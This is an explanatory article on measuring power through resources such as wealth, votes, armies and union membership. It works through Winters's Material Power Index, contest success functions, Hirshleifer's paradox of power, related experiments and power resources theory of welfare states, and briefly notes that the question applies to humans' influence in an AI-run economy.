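# Resource-based indicators of power and the gap between resources and outcomes

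## What does it mean to measure power by the resources someone holds?

A resource-based indicator of power is a count of something that a person, group or state holds, such as money, votes, members, soldiers or legal authority. Political scientists, sociologists and economists use these counts to estimate how far the holder can get its way, because wealth and armies are easier to find in records than influence is. They have argued for decades about how well the counts work, in studies of welfare states, wars, elections, lobbying and constitutional reform. The argument now applies to artificial intelligence too. If AI systems come to do most of the work in an economy, the share of capital, computing power or legal authority that humans still hold may or may not be a good guide to how much influence they keep.

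The 2024 US presidential election is a small-scale example of the difficulty of measuring power by resources. Kamala Harris lost to Donald Trump despite raising $2 billion to his $1.5 billion, according to figures the political scientist Jeffrey Winters gave in the PBS interview *How Oligarchs Dominate Our Democracies* (2026).

The money in this case was a *power resource*, meaning anything an actor holds that it can use to reward, punish or persuade others. Harris's *resource share*, her holding divided by the total held by the actors being compared, was 2 / (2 + 1.5), or about 57%. *Conversion* means turning a resource into influence over a particular decision. A campaign converts dollars into advertisements and staff, which may then win votes. *Influence* is the difference an actor makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without that actor. *Power* is the capacity to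 have influence, even when the actor isn't using it.

Harris's $2 billion was the larger share of the money and did not bring her the win, but it may still have had an effect. Without it she might have lost by much more, though there is no way to observe that election. Winters thinks that money has much of its effect about two years before anyone votes, when would-be candidates look for rich backers and those who find none cannot go forward. If he is right, the backers had influence over the 2024 election whichever candidate won.

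An *indicator* is a countable quantity that stands for something nobody can observe directly, and its *validity* is how closely it varies with that thing. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies who holds power in the United States, assumes that research on power needs indicators, and the dispute is over which kind to use.

### Resources, actors, outcomes

*Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (Hart, 1976) gives the standard list of ways to measure power. A researcher can measure an actor's control over resources, over other actors, or over events and outcomes.

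Measuring power by control over resources requires the least data. For states, the researcher collects figures on troops, economic output, population or energy use, most of which governments publish. The researcher can do this for every country over many years without knowing what any government wanted.

Measuring control over actors requires much more information than measuring control over resources. To say that A controls B, one has to know what B did, what A wanted B to do, and what B would have done if left alone. One has to know this for every directed pair of actors, and twenty states make 380 such pairs. Dependence, for instance in trade, is not a reliable shortcut for measuring control, and Hart's notes list cases where it fails. Iceland answered British economic pressure in 1953 by selling to the Soviet Union instead. Cuba moved its trade away from the United States in 1959–60,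 and Albania moved its trade from the Soviet Union to China in 1961. Rhodesia found no such substitute between 1966 and 1968, but it accepted the loss and still refused to change its constitution to give Black citizens equal treatment.

Hart prefers to measure control over events, mainly because it is the only one of the three approaches that allows for interdependence and collective action. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, could raise the price of crude together, but any member that raised it alone would have lost buyers to other sellers. A measure that covers only pairs of states cannot capture this kind of power.

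For the arithmetic Hart draws on a model by the sociologist James Coleman. Each actor has some control over each event and some interest in each event. An actor's power is the sum of its control over events, with each event weighted by its value, and an event is valuable to the extent that powerful actors care about it. Suppose that A fully controls event 1 and B fully controls event 2. A puts 20% of its interest in event 1 and 80% in event 2, while B splits its interest evenly. If the two powers add up to 1, A's power *a* has to satisfy

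*a* = 0.2*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* ≈ 0.38, and B has the other 0.62. Each actor controls exactly one event, so a count of resources would call them equals. B comes out stronger because A badly wants something that B controls. Hernes (1974), in *Political Resource Transformation*, builds the same idea into a definition: your resources are the actions you control that other people care about, and your power shrinks to the extent that they control what you care about.

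This approach requires numerical estimates of control and interest. Hart suggests having several coders make these estimates separately and then correct one another, ideally with a new set of estimates for how each actor sees the situation. This is slow, and coders who have to guess a government's control over an event may often look at its resources first.

The researcher also cannot skip the estimates and count wins instead. A small state that always happens to want what its large neighbor wants will be on the winning side every time, even if it has no influence. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's version of this point, that getting a desired outcome without intervening is no evidence of power.

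Resource counts dominate largely because they are feasible to collect. They are also available before a decision is made, which any forecast requires, and they capture power that nobody has visibly exercised, which was part of the sociologist Walter Korpi's case for them.

### One index worked through

Winters's Material Power Index is about as simple as a resource measure gets. He presented it in The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), an essay arguing that the United States is an oligarchy and a democracy at once. The index divides a person's income or wealth by the average for the bottom 90% of the population:

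index = (person's wealth) / (average wealth of the bottom 90%).

An average member of the bottom 90% therefore scores 1. Paul Krugman, writing for the Stone Center (2025), puts the net worth of Americans near the middle of the distribution at about $250,000. With that figure as a rough substitute for the base, someone with $1 billion scores 4,000.

*What Do United States Billionaires Want from Government?* (Page and Seawright, 2014) reports a version that Winters and Benjamin Page computed for the year 2000. Each member of the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, scored 59,619. The reported wealth shares allow a rough check. The 400 held 3.7% of all wealth, or 0.00925% each. The bottom 90%, some 180 million people, held 28.7%, or about 0.00000016% each. The first figure is around 58,000 times the second, and rounding accounts for the rest of the difference. More recently,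 Winters told Democracy Now! that the average Forbes 400 member has 140,000 times the wealth of the median American, while the richest senators in Imperial Rome had 16,000 times the wealth of the average person there.

| Holding measured | Whom the index compares | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | The very richest with the bottom-90% average | just over 10,000 | Winters, 2011 |
| Wealth | The very richest with the bottom-90% average | 30,000 | Winters, 2011 |
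| Wealth without home equity | The very richest with the bottom-90% average | 50,000 | Winters, 2011 |
| Wealth in 2000 | Forbes 400 members with the bottom-90% average | 59,619 | Page and Seawright |
| Wealth, 2026 figure | Average Forbes 400 member with the median American | 140,000 | Democracy Now! |

These are all reasonable ways to calculate the ratio, but their results differ by a factor of fourteen. Part of the difference is real growth in fortunes, and part comes from changes in the denominator. Leaving out home equity raises the ratio from 30,000 to 50,000, which suggests that it removes roughly two-fifths of what the bottom 90% own. The median is also a different base from the bottom-90% average. Any trend in power inferred from comparing the first and last rows would therefore partly reflect a change of method.

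If power is measured by votes instead of wealth, every citizen scores 1, including billionaires. The Forbes 400 held 3.7% of the wealth but could cast at most 400 ballots, about 0.0002% of the total, so their share of the wealth was about 18,500 times their share of the votes. Winters calls these two resources wealth power and participation power, and argues that American politics operates through both.

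Putting them on one scale is hard, and he says "there is no precise algorithm for translating financial power into political power." He is confident that $1 million buys far more political power than $100, but thinks that a person with a spare $1 billion may or may not have a thousand times the power of a person with $1 million. Page and Seawright argue that the figure of 59,619 measures influence only if influence is exactly proportional to wealth, and they see no particular reason to believe that it is. Influence could rise more slowly than wealth, but it could also rise faster, since a billionaire has met every ordinary need and can put a larger fraction of the fortune into politics.

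The raw shares are also uncertain. A US Federal Reserve survey put the top 1%'s share of national wealth at 34.3%, which would exceed the bottom 90%'s 28.7%, but an estimate from estate-tax records put the top 1%'s share at only 20.8%.

### The vehicle and the power

A more basic complaint is that the index measures the wrong kind of thing. The philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished a power from its *vehicle*, the ingredient or feature that gives something the power. Alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to make people drunk, but the alcohol is distinct from that power. Peter Morriss adopted the distinction in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) and accused social scientists of the *vehicle fallacy*, which is to treat what gives someone a power as the power itself. Wealth and armies would both be vehicles in this sense. Holsti makes much the same complaint in *The Concept of Power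 in the Study of International Relations*, arguing that people who use "power" to mean a country's military forces are describing its military capability, not the influence it wields.

Hernes retells an example of the gap between resources and outcomes. A man sits in a closed box, and another man outside can kill him by pressing a button. The man outside orders him to do something. If the man outside can't see into the box, he can't know whether the order was carried out, so the threat is useless to him, even though the ability to kill is about as strong a resource as one person can hold over another.

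For Morriss, researchers can still count resources as evidence of power. The alcohol content on a label is similarly good evidence of how intoxicating a drink will be. Researchers go wrong when they equate resources with power and then stop checking whether the two still correspond.

Dowding, in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), thinks even this concedes too much to the critics. He argues that reducing power to resources is no fallacy if the resources are measured relationally, because what a sum of money can do depends on how much everyone else has. The Material Power Index partly meets this condition, since it divides by other people's holdings. But Dowding also concludes that strategy is part of the concept of power, and the index leaves strategy out, so it gives the same score to a billionaire whom nobody opposes and one who faces an equally rich opponent.

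### Power over whom, and about what

The most damaging objection to measuring power as a single total comes from Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). He was writing shortly after the American defeat in Vietnam, when commentators kept asking how the strongest state in the world could lose to such a weak one. Baldwin called this the paradox of unrealized power. One explanation is that the strong side had the resources but lacked the skill or the will to convert them into power. Baldwin prefers another explanation. He compares the loser to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker," meaning that the analyst misjudged what the resources were good for.

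Analysts who can blame any defeat on a lack of will can never discover that their indicator of power was bad.

Baldwin proposes stating the *scope* of a power (over which matters) and its *domain* (over which people) before adding anything up. Bombers with nuclear weapons may help deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea had seized. A resource can even become a liability. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would lose. Similarly, no one can judge whether an architect's materials are adequate without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

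Measuring power by resources depends on a claim about *fungibility*, the ease with which one resource can stand in for another. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter nuclear attack has no market in which to trade some of that ability for leadership of the developing world. Without market prices, nobody knows how many tanks equal how many allies, which is a standing problem for the national capability indices that combine soldiers, industry and population into one score. Menge goes further in *The role of power in social explanation*, arguing that access to resources does not identify any stable causal capacity, because what resources can do depends on social conditions.

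Baldwin's objection does not seem to apply equally to every resource. He expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to work across many situations, and in FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025) Winters calls money the most versatile form of wealth. If any single-resource index can survive the objection, it is probably one that counts money. Even so, societies put up barriers to converting one resource into another. Hernes points out that a vote belongs to one person, for one purpose, on one day, whereas money has none of these limits. The secret ballot puts the voter in something like the closed box, this time for the voter's protection, because a buyer who cannot check how the voter voted has little reason to buy the vote.

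Winters claims that the very rich act as a bloc only to defend their fortunes, and that they disagree about abortion or immigration like everybody else. If so, the index should be informative about taxes on the rich and close to useless on most other questions. This narrower claim is much better than a general one about who is powerful, because evidence could show it to be false.

Testing the index requires fixing it and its scope in advance, then checking whether it predicts outcomes in cases not used to design it. Winters's main example does not do this. In the 1920s the richest Americans got the top rate of income tax down to 25%, from 77% in 1918, and much of the burden moved to the merely affluent just below them. Winters explains this by the gap in scores, which are 125 or more for the richest and four to seven for the affluent, but the scores come from recent data and he already knew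 who had won. A review of his book *Oligarchy* in La Vie des idées similarly objects that in several of the historical cases he assumes, without showing it, that the rulers' motive was to defend wealth.

A useful indicator also has to change when influence changes, and the same history offers some evidence that income does. The richest Americans lost badly on taxes in the following decades, as the top rate rose to 63% in 1932 and 94% in 1944. By 1955 the real incomes of the top 0.1% were 20% below their level of 1915–20, while average working-class incomes had doubled since about 1920. An index of top incomes relative to working-class incomes would therefore have fallen to roughly two-fifths of its earlier value as the group's influence over taxes declined. The crash of 1929 cut top incomes before the tax increases, which fits the idea that lost resources meant lost influence. But the high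 taxes then helped to keep top incomes down, so part of the fall was a result of lost influence. Separating the two effects would require comparing yearly index scores with yearly tax decisions to see which changed first.

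## Why can a larger share of resources bring no larger share of wins?

The Material Power Index takes no account of opponents, or of how much of a fortune its owner spends on politics. Economists who study conflict allow for both with a *contest success function*, a formula giving each side's chance of winning from what each side spends on the contest. If side 1 spends x₁ and side 2 spends x₂, the usual version gives side 1 a chance of

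p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ).

In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) apply formulas of this kind to armies, lawsuits and lobbying. They add that many conflicts end in a compromise whose terms depend on what each side could expect from an all-out fight. So p₁ can also stand for side 1's share of whatever the two are fighting over.

The formula counts only what each side spends, so unspent resources don't affect its result. A side's share of resources can mislead because the richer side may not spend more, and because spending more may not bring more wins.

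### How decisive is spending?

The exponent m measures the *decisiveness* of spending, which is how strongly a lead in spending improves the odds. The ratio of the two sides' chances of winning is p₁/p₂ = (x₁/x₂)ᵐ. When m is 0, the contest is a coin toss, whatever anyone spends. When m is 1, it works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket and a side's chance of winning is its share of the tickets (Clarke and Sopher, 2017, *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*). When m is very large, the side that spends slightly more is almost certain to win.

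Suppose one side spends $70 and the other $30. The bigger spender wins about 60% of the time at m = 0.5, 70% at m = 1 and 84% at m = 2. Its share of wins equals its share of spending only at m = 1.

Even then, the two sides have to start level. Skaperdas and Vaidya use a version of the formula with a weight ψ, between 0 and 1, for any built-in advantage:

p₁ = ψx₁ᵐ / (ψx₁ᵐ + (1 − ψ)x₂ᵐ).

The advantage might be mountains or better technology in a war, or the truth in a lawsuit if the court is good at finding it. A side with ψ = 0.3 that outspends its opponent by 70 to 30 at m = 1 has only an even chance of winning, because 0.3 × 70 and 0.7 × 30 both equal 21.

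A judge's or regulator's existing opinion enters the formula as another weight. That opinion need not favor the truth, and regulators sometimes come to share the outlook of the industry they regulate. A rich company might then win because the regulator already agrees with it, while an observer who looked only at spending would attribute the win to money.

### Stakes and spending

How much a side spends depends on what winning is worth to it. Suppose that side 1 values the prize at V₁ and side 2 values it at V₂, that m is 1, and that nobody gets their spending back. Side 1 then wants to maximize

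V₁ × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². It keeps spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which happens when V₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)². Side 2 stops when V₂x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)². The right-hand sides are the same, so V₁x₂ = V₂x₁, and therefore

x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂.

The two sides spend in proportion to how much they value the prize. If both value it at $100, each spends $25 and the odds are even. If side 1 values it at $200 and side 2 at $100, side 1 spends about $44, side 2 spends about $22, and side 1 wins two times in three. Neither side's wealth enters the calculation, so side 1 still wins two times in three even if it has only $44 and side 2 has $1 billion.

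Wealth does matter when one side can't afford the amount it would like to spend. Suppose both sides value the prize at $100 but side 2 has only $9. Side 2 spends all of it, side 1's best reply is $21, and side 1 wins 70% of the time. Side 1 would spend the same $21 whether it had a thousand dollars or a billion. Giving side 2 another $16 would make the odds even, and money beyond that wouldn't change them.

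This gives one reason to expect the pattern Winters describes, in which the very rich unite to defend their fortunes, where they have the most at stake, and on little else. It may also explain why old elites sometimes spend more on informal influence after a reform takes away their formal power. Spending can also depend on the expected result, as when donors back likely winners, so it is hard to infer influence from a record of who spent more and who won.

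*The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) tested the prediction that spending depends on the prize and not on the budget. Its 267 subjects competed in groups of three for a prize of 180 tokens, over 25 rounds, with a chance of winning equal to their share of the group's spending. Every member of a group had the same budget, which was 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round depending on the session. In theory each should have spent 40 tokens a round at every budget. Average spending was about 46 tokens with the smallest budget, 70 with the middle one and 46 with the largest.

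People with six times as much money spent no more on the contest, although the rise to 70 clearly contradicts the theory. Baik and colleagues think that a prize of fixed size matters less to someone with a large budget. Their explanation is supported by the finding that subjects with the middle budget also spent less when they received an extra payment they could not use in the contest. But everyone in a group was equally rich, so the experiment shows how people respond to having more money, not to having more than their opponents.

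### The paradox of power

In the contests above, the prize came from outside. In war and much of politics, the two sides also produce what they fight over, so whatever they spend on fighting reduces the amount left to win. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, found that in this case the poorer side often gains ground on the richer one. He argues that this happens because the poorer side has reason to put a larger fraction of its resources into the fight. He used the paradox to explain why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor, and his later work with Durham and Smith gives Vietnam as a military example. In Hirshleifer's model, unlike in Baldwin's explanation of that war, the weaker side can do well even when both sides have the same kind of resource.

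Heley (2022) sets out the model's equations in *The Paradox of Power*, a write-up with computer code. Each side divides its resources (R) between production (E) and fighting (F). All output goes into a common pool, which the contest success function divides according to how much each side puts into fighting.

Suppose that side 1 has 70 units and side 2 has 30, that m is 1, and that output is simply the sum of what the two sides put into production. Output is then 100 − F₁ − F₂, and side 1 receives

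F₁/(F₁ + F₂) × (100 − F₁ − F₂) = 100 × F₁/(F₁ + F₂) − F₁.

The right-hand side has the same form as the payoff in the earlier contest, with a prize of 100 and spending of F₁. Side 2's income has the same form, with F₂ in place of F₁. The numbers 70 and 30 no longer appear, so both sides are in effect competing for a prize of 100 on the same terms, and each puts 25 into fighting. That leaves 45 + 5 = 50 units of output, and each side receives 25.

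Side 1 has used 36% of its resources for fighting and side 2 has used 83%. Side 1 produced nine-tenths of the output but keeps only half of it, so side 2, the poorer side, has caught up completely. Side 2 still isn't better off than it would have been at peace, because it would have had 30 if each side had spent nothing on fighting and kept what it produced.

A higher value of m changes the result. The table shows the equilibrium for the same holdings of 70 and 30. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

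| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side puts into fighting | Poorer side puts into fighting | Total output | Richer side receives | Poorer side receives | Richer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.2 | 30 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 55% |
| 4 | 37.6 | 30 | 32.4 | 23.1 | 9.4 | 71% |

Incomes are equal until m reaches 1.5. Beyond that, the poorer side would like to put in more than its 30 units but can't, so the richer side earns more. The richer side started with 70% of the resources, but at m = 2 it still receives less than 70% of output. Its share of output doesn't exceed 70% until m passes about 3.8, which fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the rich get relatively richer only when conflict is decisive enough.

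Equalization also fails at m = 1 if the poorer side holds less than a quarter of the combined resources, because it then has too little to put the equilibrium amount into fighting. With holdings of 90 and 10, the poorer side puts all 10 units into fighting and the richer side puts in about 22. The poorer side then receives an income of about 22 and the richer side about 47. The poorer side's share of the income is 32%, which is far from equality but more than three times its share of the resources.

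The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that everything both sides produce goes into a common pool. Suppose holdings are again 70 and 30, but half of what each side produces is safe from the other. Each side then puts only 12.5 units into fighting, and the richer side ends up with 47.5 and the poorer side with 27.5. Both are better off than if everything went into the pool, and the richer side keeps half of its original 40-unit lead. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that modern states, with their laws and divided powers, give property this kind of protection. If so, the paradox should be weaker between two companies in a well-run country than between two armies.

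With a built-in advantage of ψ = 2/3 at m = 1, the richer side takes 59% of the output while putting less into fighting than its opponent does. The richer side also does better when the two sides' work is complementary, meaning that each side's work makes the other's more productive. The poorer side's work is then scarce and therefore valuable in production, which gives that side a reason to fight less. In one version of Heley's production formula, with the complementarity parameter set at 2, the richer side's share is about 58%.

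These conditions make it hard to tell whether the model explains a particular event. For example, the rise in American top tax rates after 1932 looks like the poor gaining on the rich through politics. To attribute it to the paradox of power, we would need evidence that poorer Americans put a larger fraction of their resources into politics than the rich did.

### Unequal budgets in the laboratory

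In an experiment, the researcher sets the decisiveness parameter m and each side's holdings, and can see exactly how much each side puts into the fight. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects. Subjects divided their holdings between joint production and conflict, under two levels of decisiveness. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others changed partners every round.

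Durham and colleagues found that subjects mostly behaved as the equilibrium predicts, pursuing their own income rather than the pair's. They drifted somewhat toward cooperation, especially those with fixed partners, and the drift was stronger by the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. Partners seem to have slowly learned to fight less.

Baik and colleagues read the experiment as support for the paradox of power, as do Clarke and Sopher, who point to the result that greater decisiveness led to more conflict. The model predicts this, as the table shows, but it is only indirect evidence that the poor catch up, because fighting could increase with decisiveness even if the richer side stayed ahead at every level.

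In *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017) gave players unequal resources and compared a noisy conflict, in which spending more only improved the odds of winning, with a decisive one, in which the bigger spender always won. According to Clarke and Sopher's summary, inequality between the players fell in the noisy version and grew in the decisive one. Hirshleifer's model predicts this pattern.

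Clarke and Sopher's own experiment is less favorable to the model. They recruited 107 students at Rutgers University. In the unequal sessions, they gave one player in each pair seven units and the other three. Each player divided the units between a private defense fund and a joint fund, to which the experimenters added one unit. The pair then bargained over the joint fund. If they failed to agree, a random draw gave all of it to one player, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of total defense spending.

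In equilibrium, both players should have put three units into defense, which would have given them equal odds. The poorer players put in 2.12 on average and the richer ones 4.38. At those averages, the richer player would win about 67% of the draws, which is much closer to the 70% predicted by a simple count of holdings than to the 50% predicted by the equilibrium.

Poorer players had to spend everything on defense to match the prediction, but about half the time they held something back. Richer players could spend more than predicted, and they did. Clarke and Sopher cite a review of similar experiments in which 28 of 30 studies found significantly more spending than the theory predicts. Overspending gives wealth an influence it lacks in the model, because only people with money to spare can overspend. Clarke and Sopher also found that having more resources raised a player's earnings only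 by allowing more spending on defense, which fits the model's assumption that unspent resources have no effect.

They also tried a steeper version of the contest, in which each extra unit of defense improved the odds more. In this version, the theory predicts that the richer player stays ahead, with expected earnings of 2.92 units against 1.08, because the poorer player runs out of units.

*‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?* (Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2015) reports contests between two teams of three. Each member decided how much to contribute, and so could free ride on the others. In the equal sessions, every member had 50 tokens. In the unequal sessions, each member of the poorer team had 45, 40 or 20 tokens, and each member of the richer team had 55, 60 or 80 respectively. In theory, these differences should not have affected how much a team contributed, because even the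 poorest team had enough tokens to contribute the equilibrium amount.

There was some evidence that poorer teams contributed more under moderate inequality than teams in equal contests did, even though they had less to give. When the split was 20 against 80, this extra effort disappeared, and members of the rich teams contributed no more than people with the same holdings who had no rival team. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues call the first response doggedness and the second disengagement. If contests outside the laboratory work similarly, a very large lead in resources may be partly offset because the people who have it put in less effort.

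### Votes and majorities

When a group decides by vote, a member's share of wins can differ from its share of votes even if no one spends anything. Suppose three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 of the 100 seats in a parliament that decides by simple majority. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can pass one together, so the party with 3 seats is as able to complete a majority as the party with 49. In practice the parties' views also matter, since some pairs would never work together. If the largest party then takes two seats from the second, it has 51 and can win every vote alone. Its share has risen by two percentage points, and the party with 3 seats can no longer change any result, though it has lost no seats. By comparison, a side with 51% of the spending in a contest with m = 2 would have only a 52% chance of winning.

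## Do strong unions and left parties produce larger welfare states?

According to *power resources theory*, welfare states depend on the balance of resources between classes, which differs from country to country and can change. The theory starts from the fact that workers outnumber employers, which gives them an advantage in elections that they lack in the labor market. Walter Korpi, John Stephens and Gøsta Esping-Andersen developed it in the late 1970s and the 1980s, mainly to explain why Scandinavian welfare states were more generous than others. Their explanation differed from a common view at the time, that welfare states grow as economies industrialize, whoever governs, and from the view of many Marxists that welfare states exist to keep capitalism stable.

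Refslund and Arnholtz (2022), in *Power resource theory revisited*, explain why Korpi thought workers and owners of capital start out unequal. A small number of people own most capital, which they can mobilize easily and use for almost any purpose. Workers have their labor, and perhaps a skill that loses its value when the occupation changes, so their main alternative is to organize.

Bradley, Huber and colleagues (2003), in *Distribution and Redistribution in Postindustrial Democracies*, separate two ways unions can affect incomes. First, unions bargain over pay, which should narrow the gap between incomes before taxes. Second, they support left parties, which enter government and then raise taxes and pay benefits that favor people on lower incomes.

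Welfare benefits can in turn help unions. Esping-Andersen used the word *decommodification* for the degree to which people can maintain their standard of living without depending on the market. Campillo and Sola (2020) explain in *Power Resources Theory* that workers with this security compete less with one another, so they can organize more easily. This makes the theory harder to test, because a correlation between strong unions and generous benefits could come from influence in either direction.

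### Strikes that never happen

Korpi argued in 1985 that resources often affect the result even when they aren't used, because using power consumes resources and the other side can anticipate its use. Weaker actors avoid fights they expect to lose, so stronger ones rarely need to fight. In a contest success function, by contrast, unused resources have no effect.

Suppose a union and an employer are dividing $100, a strike would cost each of them $10, and the winner of the strike would take everything. If the union would win 80% of the time, a strike is worth $70 to the union on average and $10 to the employer. Both do better with a settlement that gives the union between $70 and $90, so there is no strike. If the union would win only 20% of the time, both do better with a settlement that gives it between $10 and $30, and again there is no strike. A researcher who measured power by counting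 strikes would score the two unions the same.

Korpi and Michael Shalev rejected strikes as an indicator of power for a related reason. According to Campillo and Sola, the two found that strikes became rarer as labor movements grew stronger, because the movements could pursue their aims through government instead. In Sweden, industrial conflict fell sharply after the Social Democrats established a firm hold on power in the mid-1930s.

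This is a good argument against measuring power by visible conflict, but it doesn't show that resource counts are better. A quiet workplace may have a powerful union or a powerless one, and somebody who already believes the theory could explain either. The two unions in the example differ in how much of the $100 they get, so resource counts have to predict outcomes. Otherwise, the appeal to anticipated reactions becomes another way to protect a bad indicator, like the appeals to a lack of will that Baldwin complained about.

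### Members and cabinet seats

The most common indicator of workers' resources is *union density*, the percentage of employees who belong to a union. Some studies also score how far unions act through a single central organization. Researchers measure the strength of left parties by their votes, seats in parliament or time in government. Bradley and colleagues add up a *left cabinet share* from 1946 onward. A year in which the left governs alone scores 1, and a year in coalition scores the left's fraction of the governing parties' seats. Four years in which a left party held 60 of a coalition's 150 seats would add 1.6.

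Union density is not a resource share in the sense used so far, because it leaves out employers' resources. Korpi's theory concerns the balance between the two sides, and a change in density can overstate or understate the change in that balance. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, density fell from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Over roughly the same period, the share of private-sector employees in firms that belong to an employers' organization fell only from 59% to about 55%.

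Union density can also rise when unions have gained nothing. It rose in several countries in 2020 because non-union workers lost their jobs faster than union members. Membership is near or above 50% only in Norway and in a few countries, such as Sweden and Denmark, where bodies linked to unions administer unemployment benefits. Where benefits are run this way, some people may join for the insurance and have no wish to strike.

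Feminist scholars criticized how the welfare state was measured. Esping-Andersen had measured decommodification by how accessible and generous sickness, unemployment and pension benefits were. Those benefits often depend on a history of steady employment, which many women lacked. Campillo and Sola report studies finding that childcare services and support for families depended largely on the strength of feminist movements allied with left parties, a resource that union membership figures don't measure.

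### Redistribution in fourteen democracies

Bradley and colleagues tested the theory on 14 rich democracies, using 61 observations from household surveys between the late 1960s and 1997. Stephens, one of the theory's founders, was on the team. They measured inequality by the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when every household has the same income and 100 when one household has everything (they also write it on a scale from 0 to 1). They measured redistribution as the percentage by which taxes and benefits reduced the Gini.

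The study included only households headed by someone aged 25 to 59. Swedes who expect a good public pension save little privately, so they look destitute in old age if benefits are not counted, and the pension looks like a very large transfer from rich to poor. An earlier study that included pensioners put Swedish redistribution in 1981 at 53%. Without pensioners, the figure was 34%.

The table shows averages for three groups of countries. Generosity is a standardized score for taxes and non-pension benefits relative to the size of the economy.

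| Countries | Union density | Left cabinet share since 1946, in years | Generosity | Gini before taxes and benefits | Reduction in Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland | 71% | 27 | 1.52 | 31.5 | 33.6% |
| Belgium, Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland | 32% | 10 | 0.58 | 35.3 | 21.9% |
| Australia, Canada, UK, US | 31% | 7 | −1.73 | 37.8 | 21.4% |

The Nordic countries fit the theory well. The continental European and English-speaking countries had almost the same union density as each other and fairly similar amounts of left government, but the continental countries had much larger welfare states. They also averaged 20 years of Christian democratic government, while the English-speaking countries had none. The Netherlands, with 26% union density, had the most generous welfare state in the sample. Yet the continental and English-speaking countries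 reduced inequality by nearly the same amount. In these averages, labor's resources are a better guide to how much a welfare state redistributes than to how large it is.

The regressions also link left government to larger welfare states and more redistribution. Bradley and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, which makes variables with different scales comparable. An increase of one standard deviation in left government was associated with an increase of 0.67 in taxes and benefits, and an increase of one in taxes and benefits was associated with an increase of 0.63 in redistribution. Multiplying the two gives left government an effect of 0.42 on redistribution through the size of the welfare state. Left governments also redistributed more at any given size, probably because their taxes were more progressive and more of their benefits went to people on low incomes. Their total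 effect on redistribution was 0.75. Christian democratic government was also associated with bigger budgets, but its total effect on redistribution was −0.18, which was not statistically significant.

Union density had a standardized effect of −0.50 on inequality before taxes and benefits. Union density ten percentage points higher was associated with a Gini about 1.1 points lower.

These effects are large, but the data can't show whether unions or left governments were responsible for them. Union density and left cabinet share had a correlation of 0.80. With the same other variables included, a model using density explained 82% of the variation in redistribution, and one using left cabinet share explained 81%. Bradley and colleagues chose left government as the cause on historical grounds. Parliaments made the big decisions about welfare programs, and Australia's strong labor movement could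 not build a generous welfare state while the left was out of office. Their choice seems reasonable, but the regression results don't establish it. The 61 observations also come from only 14 countries, and something else about the Nordic ones could have produced strong unions, left governments and redistribution together.

The Nordic countries had the least inequality to begin with and redistributed the most. This counts against a rival explanation from some economists, who expect more redistribution where incomes are more unequal because the typical voter has more to gain from it.

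### American unions since 1936

Evidence from within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing Sweden with the United States. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) combines about 980,000 responses to more than 500 surveys, mostly Gallup polls, that asked about union membership from 1936 on. Official surveys began asking only in 1973, when American unions were already in steady decline.

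Union households had incomes roughly 10–20% higher than otherwise similar households throughout the period, and the gain was larger for people with less education. Farber and colleagues estimated what the income distribution would have looked like if union households had earned the same as similar non-union households. The Gini fell by 5.3 points between 1936 and 1968, and unions accounted for 1.25 points (24%) of the fall. It rose by 14.4 points between 1968 and 2014, and unions accounted for about 10% of the rise.

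That method misses any effect on other workers, such as raises that employers give to keep a union out, and any effect through politics. Farber and colleagues also compared national union density with national inequality over time, which would pick up both effects. In that comparison, unions accounted for 35% of the fall in inequality and 21% of the rise. The researchers regard these figures as upper bounds because many other things changed in the same years.

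Two federal policies helped unions in some states more than in others, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect. The Wagner Act of 1935 legalized union organizing, and during the Second World War the government promoted unions at firms with defense contracts. Judging by the states where these policies had the most effect, a ten-point increase in union density cut the income share of the top 10% by 6.2 points and raised labor's share of income by 3.3 points. Defense production for the Korean War, which came without the pro-union rules, raised neither union density nor equality.

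In a simpler comparison of states over time, a ten-point rise in union density goes with a fall of only about 0.4 points in the top 10%'s income share. The estimate from the two policies is about fifteen times larger. Unions may have had more effect in the 1930s and 1940s, or the estimate may include other effects of the New Deal and the war. Farber and colleagues advise "extreme caution" in applying the estimate to other periods.

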